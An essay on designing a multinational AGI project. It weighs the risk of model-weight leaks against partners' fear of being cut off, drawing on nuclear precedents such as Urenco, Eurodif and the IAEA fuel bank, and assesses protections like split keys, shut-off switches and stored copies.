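Even partners as friendly as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands could cause trouble for a joint AI project. A rival can steal the technology from partners that hold a copy, while those without one depend on the host for continued access and may start their own programmes as a precaution. Keeping everything in the host country is the easiest way to prevent leaks, but it rules out giving partners a copy, which is the easiest way to reassure them.

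### Does sharing spread the technology?

When Forethought proposed an AGI project modelled on Intelsat, one reader objected that it would be hard, perhaps impossible, to stop the technology from spreading out of a multinational project, and that this alone might make the idea a bad one. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the proposal with William MacAskill, replied that some spread might be good because it would stop one country from gaining too much power. She also suggested limiting the membership and requiring strong security from members and contractors. An AGI project could also withhold some technical information, whereas Intelsat shared all of it.

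Hadshar added MacAskill's argument that members of a joint project would lose their reason to develop frontier AI themselves and perhaps publish the weights. Published weights are available to everybody, whereas a thief usually keeps what he steals. A joint project that sometimes leaked could therefore still spread the technology less than several national programmes would. Whether it would depends on how often members leak and how many of them would otherwise have built a frontier system.

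### What Khan took from Urenco

A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from Urenco, a consortium that combined British, Dutch and West German work on enrichment. He worked for FDO, a subcontractor of the Dutch partner. According to Laufer (2005), *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of starting in May 1972. He had no official clearance, but his employers allowed the visit, and he went back many times. In September 1974, four months after India's nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister offering his services. Later that year the Dutch partner asked him to translate the designs of two advanced German centrifuges, and he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days.

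Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he joined FDO, and in October 1975 he lost his enrichment work. That December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, and its early centrifuges were adapted from one of the German designs. Khan's network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya, and probably to North Korea.

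Sharing among the members made this leak much worse. Khan copied German designs in the Netherlands, so West Germany lost its secrets through a Dutch subcontractor it didn't control. If the three countries had worked separately, Khan might have stolen only Dutch designs.

National projects also leak, as when Linwei Ding took chip files from Google, so the Urenco case doesn't prove that multinational ones leak more often. Some of the damage also came from decisions unrelated to sharing. American intelligence officials wanted to keep watching Khan, so they twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him.

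Khan needed more than two years, and parts from many foreign companies, to turn his blueprints into enriched uranium. But someone who stole model weights could use them almost immediately if they had enough chips.

### How many programmes must a joint project prevent?

Suppose each country with access to the weights has a 2% chance of a serious leak every year, independent of the others. With nine countries, the chance of at least one leak in a given year is about 17% (1 − 0.98⁹). With thirty countries, it is about 45%.

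Suppose also that the first leak gives two outside states a frontier system they wouldn't otherwise have had, and that later leaks add nothing. The last column of the table compares each project with one in which a single country has access.

| Countries with access | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in five years | Extra rival systems expected in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | None |
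| 9 | 17% | 60% | 1.0 |
| 30 | 45% | 95% | 1.7 |

The nine-country project therefore has to prevent one outside programme, on average, to make up for its leaks. That seems possible if its members include Japan, South Korea, Germany and Britain, which might otherwise build something together. The thirty-country project has to prevent 1.7 programmes, so its 21 additional members must account for another 0.7. That is much less likely, because most countries couldn't build a frontier system anyway. On these numbers, a small project might be worth the risk, but a large one that gave every member access to the weights probably wouldn't be.

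The 2% is invented, and there is little evidence to estimate the real figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025, but also found that security varied across the industry and might not stop sophisticated attackers.

Some members would also be more likely to leak than others. If one of the nine had a 10% yearly chance of a leak and the others 1% each, the chance of at least one leak in a year would still be about 17%. Removing the careless member would cut it to less than 8%. Choosing carefully who gets access could therefore reduce leaks more than keeping the membership small. Countries that receive only dividends or votes add almost nothing to the risk, unless their representatives also see technical secrets.

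A leak also does less harm when outsiders are close behind. Chinese developers are perhaps six to nine months behind the frontier without stealing any weights, so stealing an ordinary new model would save them only months of work. Stealing a model that could automate AI research might harm the project far more, because the thief could use it to make further discoveries.

### Iran's share in a French plant

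Eurodif, founded in 1973, guarded its technology much more closely than Urenco did. Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran helped pay for an enrichment plant in France and could buy its fuel. Owning part of the plant was supposed to assure their supply, but only France had access to the technology. The Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* describes clear advantages for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, since the partners took no part in running the plant.

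In 1974 the Shah of Iran lent France's atomic energy agency $1 billion for the plant, which entitled Iran to buy 10% of the output. Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment in 1977. It also indirectly owned 10% of Eurodif, through a 40% stake in a company that held 25% of it, according to an official document in FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*.

Iran never received any fuel. According to the Stimson Center's *Broken past broken promises make no uranium enrichment a deal breaker*, the Europeans broke the agreement after the 1979 revolution. The Arms Control Association gives a more detailed account, in which both sides share the blame. Iran's new government had no interest in nuclear power at first, so it cancelled the agreement and demanded its loan back. By the time the two sides settled, at the end of 1991, Iran had changed its mind and wanted the fuel. France refused, arguing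 that the contract had expired in 1990. Western sanctions against Iran were in force by then.

France eventually repaid Iran's loan, a total of $1.6 billion with interest, and Iran kept its indirect shares, but France would not supply it with enriched uranium. Foreign shareholders would run the same risk under the model proposed in Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, because they could keep their shares and still be denied the technology.

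Iran has since used Eurodif to argue that it must enrich its own uranium. The dispute can't be the original reason, because the Shah had already wanted to make fuel at home until the United States persuaded him to import it. Iran also seems to have agreed to buy centrifuges from Khan in 1987, about four years before the settlement. But the dispute made later offers harder for Iran to believe. When Russia invited Iran to join a shared plant in Russia instead of enriching uranium at home, Iran gave mixed signals, and the Arms Control Association suggests that Eurodif may explain its reluctance.

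Eurodif's secrecy didn't keep Iran from getting enrichment technology either. Iran simply bought it from Khan, who had taken it from Urenco.

### A fuel bank that nobody has used

A fuel bank is meant to reassure countries that a supplier can't cut them off for political reasons. The IAEA owns one in Kazakhstan, which opened in October 2019. It holds 90 tons of low-enriched uranium, enough for three reactor reloads according to Rauf (2015). The ordinary market provides more than 380 reloads a year.

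A country can buy fuel from the bank if its supply fails, it can't get fuel anywhere else, and it is complying with its inspection agreement. The head of the IAEA decides using criteria agreed in advance. Rauf describes a dispute over whether the states that supplied the uranium should also have to consent to each sale. The agency's staff objected because a supplier with that power could cause the kind of cut-off the bank was meant to protect against.

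Countries don't have to give up enrichment to use the fuel bank. A 2006 industry report treated a promise to give it up as essential to any guarantee of supply, but the World Nuclear Association later concluded from talks with countries considering nuclear power that this condition would put them off. These countries suspected the existing suppliers of protecting a monopoly, so the condition made supply feel less secure. Forethought's demand that countries stop frontier training in return for access could easily cause the same suspicion.

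Even without the condition, many developing countries worried that the fuel bank would lead to pressure on them not to enrich uranium, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Despite qualms, fuel banks hold promise*.

There is no clear case of the bank changing a country's plans. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that nobody had asked for its fuel since it opened, according to the plant that hosts it. That alone doesn't make it a failure, since insurance can be useful to people who never claim on it. But several governments still want more control over their fuel:

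- South Korea wants standing American approval to enrich uranium, in order to secure a stable fuel supply, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches interagency team for U.S. talks on civil uranium enrichment* (2026).
- Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear agreement with the United States in July 2026 that could eventually let it enrich. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expects it to take effect in December, with enrichment depending on a two-year study of whether it would pay.
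- Kazakhstan, the bank's own host, is planning a national uranium reserve for its exclusive use, which may include low-enriched uranium, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to create 100-year uranium reserve for future nuclear power plants* (2026).

The United Arab Emirates did give up enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, which Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) contrasts with the Saudi agreement. The IAEA's board didn't approve the fuel bank until 2010, but the Emirates had already pledged money for it, so the prospect of a bank might have helped a little. Reactors and good relations with Washington were probably much more important.

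Harvey, in *From Theory to Reality*, expected fuel banks to reassure countries that only wanted electricity, but not to restrain those that wanted enrichment for prestige or to keep open the option of a bomb. Saudi Arabia fits the second group well, since its crown prince has said the kingdom would build a bomb if Iran did.

### Protecting weights from a hostile state

Someone must be able to protect a joint project's model weights before the project can decide which members should hold them. In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, set out a scale of security levels for AI. The highest, Security Level 5, could plausibly stop a high-priority operation by the world's most capable spies and hackers.

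*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives a first set of requirements for reaching SL5, with a target of 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to arrange. A joint project that started now would therefore have to operate for some time with weaker security.

Under the standard, each protected area for weights must sit within a single facility and have a physically limited connection to the outside, so that an intruder who defeated every other defence would still struggle to get the weights out. For example, a model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up about 2.8 terabytes if each parameter needs one byte. Copying it through a connection limited to one megabyte a second would take about 32 days.

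Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centres against a capable state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If no one can, a project with data centres in several countries would need staff to carry large transfers between them on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across those countries.

Running a finished model in several countries may be easier. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a Level 5 design for this, with separate compartments and links that carry data in only one direction, but it is still a design. The US government's standards are also at an early stage. Its standards institute released a first draft of security recommendations for AI data centres in the summer of 2026, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). IAPS's *Accelerating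 AI Data Center Security* warns that defences against advanced states remain underfunded.

Members would also need to check one another's security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping weights in a few places where another party can confirm that they are safe from insiders. But the inspectors would have to learn a lot about each site's defences, so each would be another person a spy could recruit.

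### Ways to share access more safely

Governments and companies could combine several devices to limit leaks, cut-offs or both.

| Device | Effect on leaks | Effect on the fear of a cut-off | Does it exist in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights split among members | Protects stored weights | Stops the host from unlocking stored weights alone | The encryption does; good enough protection for running models may not |
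| Shut-off switches held by members | Very little | Gives the host a reason not to take over | Only as a proposal |
| Data centres in member countries | Adds places to steal from | Gives members something to seize | Yes, but without Level 5 security |
| Tiered access | Keeps weights away from most users, but allows distillation | Leaves users dependent on the supplier | Yes |
| Equity | Almost none | Protects income, but not use | Yes, in some companies |
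| Stored copies | Adds another copy to protect | Lets members keep using an older model | The storage does, but no agreement to use it this way |
| Open weights | Gives up secrecy | Removes it for models already downloaded | Yes, some months behind the frontier |

### Split weights

Forethought would encrypt the weights and give each of the nine founders a piece of the key, so that no one could unlock the model unless at least six founders agreed. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to divide a secret so that six pieces reveal it and five reveal nothing. If each founder had a 2% yearly chance of losing its piece, independently of the others, the chance of six losing theirs in the same year would be about one in 200 million.

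This protects weights in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, so a thief would attack the data centre instead. Some chips can keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the processor. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) considers this insufficient for the most sensitive national-security uses and proposes research on stronger protection built into the hardware. Forethought proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible".

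The host could wait until the founders had unlocked the model and then copy it from data centres in its territory. It could also order the developer's engineers to train a new one, since they would already know how. Splitting the weights can also create a new cut-off risk, because any four founders could refuse to unlock a model that the others needed.

### Switches and foreign data centres

A shut-off switch works as a threat. If the host seizes the project, the other members can stop the host from using it too, although the switch can't give them access themselves. Under Forethought's plan, the leaders of every founding country would have access to the switches. Bostrom imagines a version in which several parties have to act together to disable the hardware.

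The number of governments needed to switch the project off matters a great deal. If any one of nine can do it, and each has a 2% chance a year of doing so by mistake or after a hacker steals its codes, the yearly risk of an accidental shutdown is 17%, the same as the yearly risk in the leak example. Requiring five governments to agree would make accidents very rare, but a member that the host had cut off would need to persuade four others to help.

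A switch also has to work on equipment that the host's engineers can open. A government that planned to break the agreement would disconnect or replace the switches first, or move the weights to a data centre without switches. Members would need chips that stopped working if anyone tampered with them, and a way to check that the host had installed those chips everywhere.

Placing data centres abroad makes a takeover harder, since the host can't send police into a building in Japan. Forethought would put half the computing power outside the United States, and Bostrom suggests that other governments could seize local data centres as a last resort if Washington broke its promises. These data centres could run any model already there, but the host could withhold new models and replacement chips, and it controls the developer. Foreign data centres wouldn't have helped in June 2026, because the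 American order applied to foreigners everywhere and Anthropic obeyed it.

The protection also works only if the host cannot lock the weights remotely. If a member can seize a working model in a crisis, a spy or a later government of that country can too.

### Tiered access, equity and binding promises

Tiered access is the easiest way to prevent theft, because most users never receive the weights. Anthropic already uses it for Fable and Mythos, and Forethought would use it for countries outside its proposed project. The host can end this access within hours, so customers can rely on it only as much as they trust the host's government.

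A legal promise could help a little. In 2007 Britain proposed an "enrichment bond", under which supplier governments would promise to grant export licences to any country that the IAEA certified as following the rules. Harvey notes that no court could punish a supplier for breaking the promise, but breaking it would expose the supplier's decision as purely political. Under a similar bond for AI, the United States might promise not to suspend a certified country's access without giving notice and publishing its reasons.

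Requiring notice before a cut-off would probably do more to prevent careless cut-offs than deliberate ones. Officials who had to give notice might look for something less drastic than barring every foreigner. But no American president is likely to accept a notice period for a model that he thinks is a working cyber weapon, and an emergency exception would cover the cases that worry other governments most.

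Equity needs no new technology either, and Bostrom would strengthen it with laws and treaties against seizing foreign shares. The host could block exports, as France did to Iran, impose special taxes, or force foreigners to sell. Investors would then trust its other companies less. That might prevent a seizure in normal times, but a government that expected its security to depend on AGI would probably accept the loss of trust.

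### Older copies as insurance

Members could also adapt the fuel bank by storing an encrypted copy of each model in a neutral country and unlocking it for any member that the host had cut off without good reason. But models suit a bank much less well than uranium does. They become outdated within months, while uranium keeps for many years, and a country that obtains usable weights can copy them without limit, which it can't do with fuel. The fuel bank also took thirteen years to open after its first donor offered the money, which is far too slow for AI.

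The stored copy would have to be newer than the best open-weight model, or members could download something just as good for free. Suppose open models are eight months behind the frontier and the stored copy is three months old. The copy would then give a member that loses access a model five months ahead of the open ones, but it would give a thief the same advantage. A newer copy would be better insurance, but a leak would be more harmful by the same amount.

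Members could escape this trade-off only by running the copy on hardware that hid the weights even from the hardware's owner. A sealed site in each region might eventually do that if RAND's design for secure data centres works. The host could still defeat the arrangement by refusing to update the copy, or by demanding a right to approve each use, as some uranium suppliers did.

Releasing open weights avoids all these negotiations but does nothing to keep the technology from rivals, so it suits models whose abilities have already spread. Such models may be enough for a hospital or a tax office, but an army that needs to match the newest system would still have to trust the host or try to build its own.
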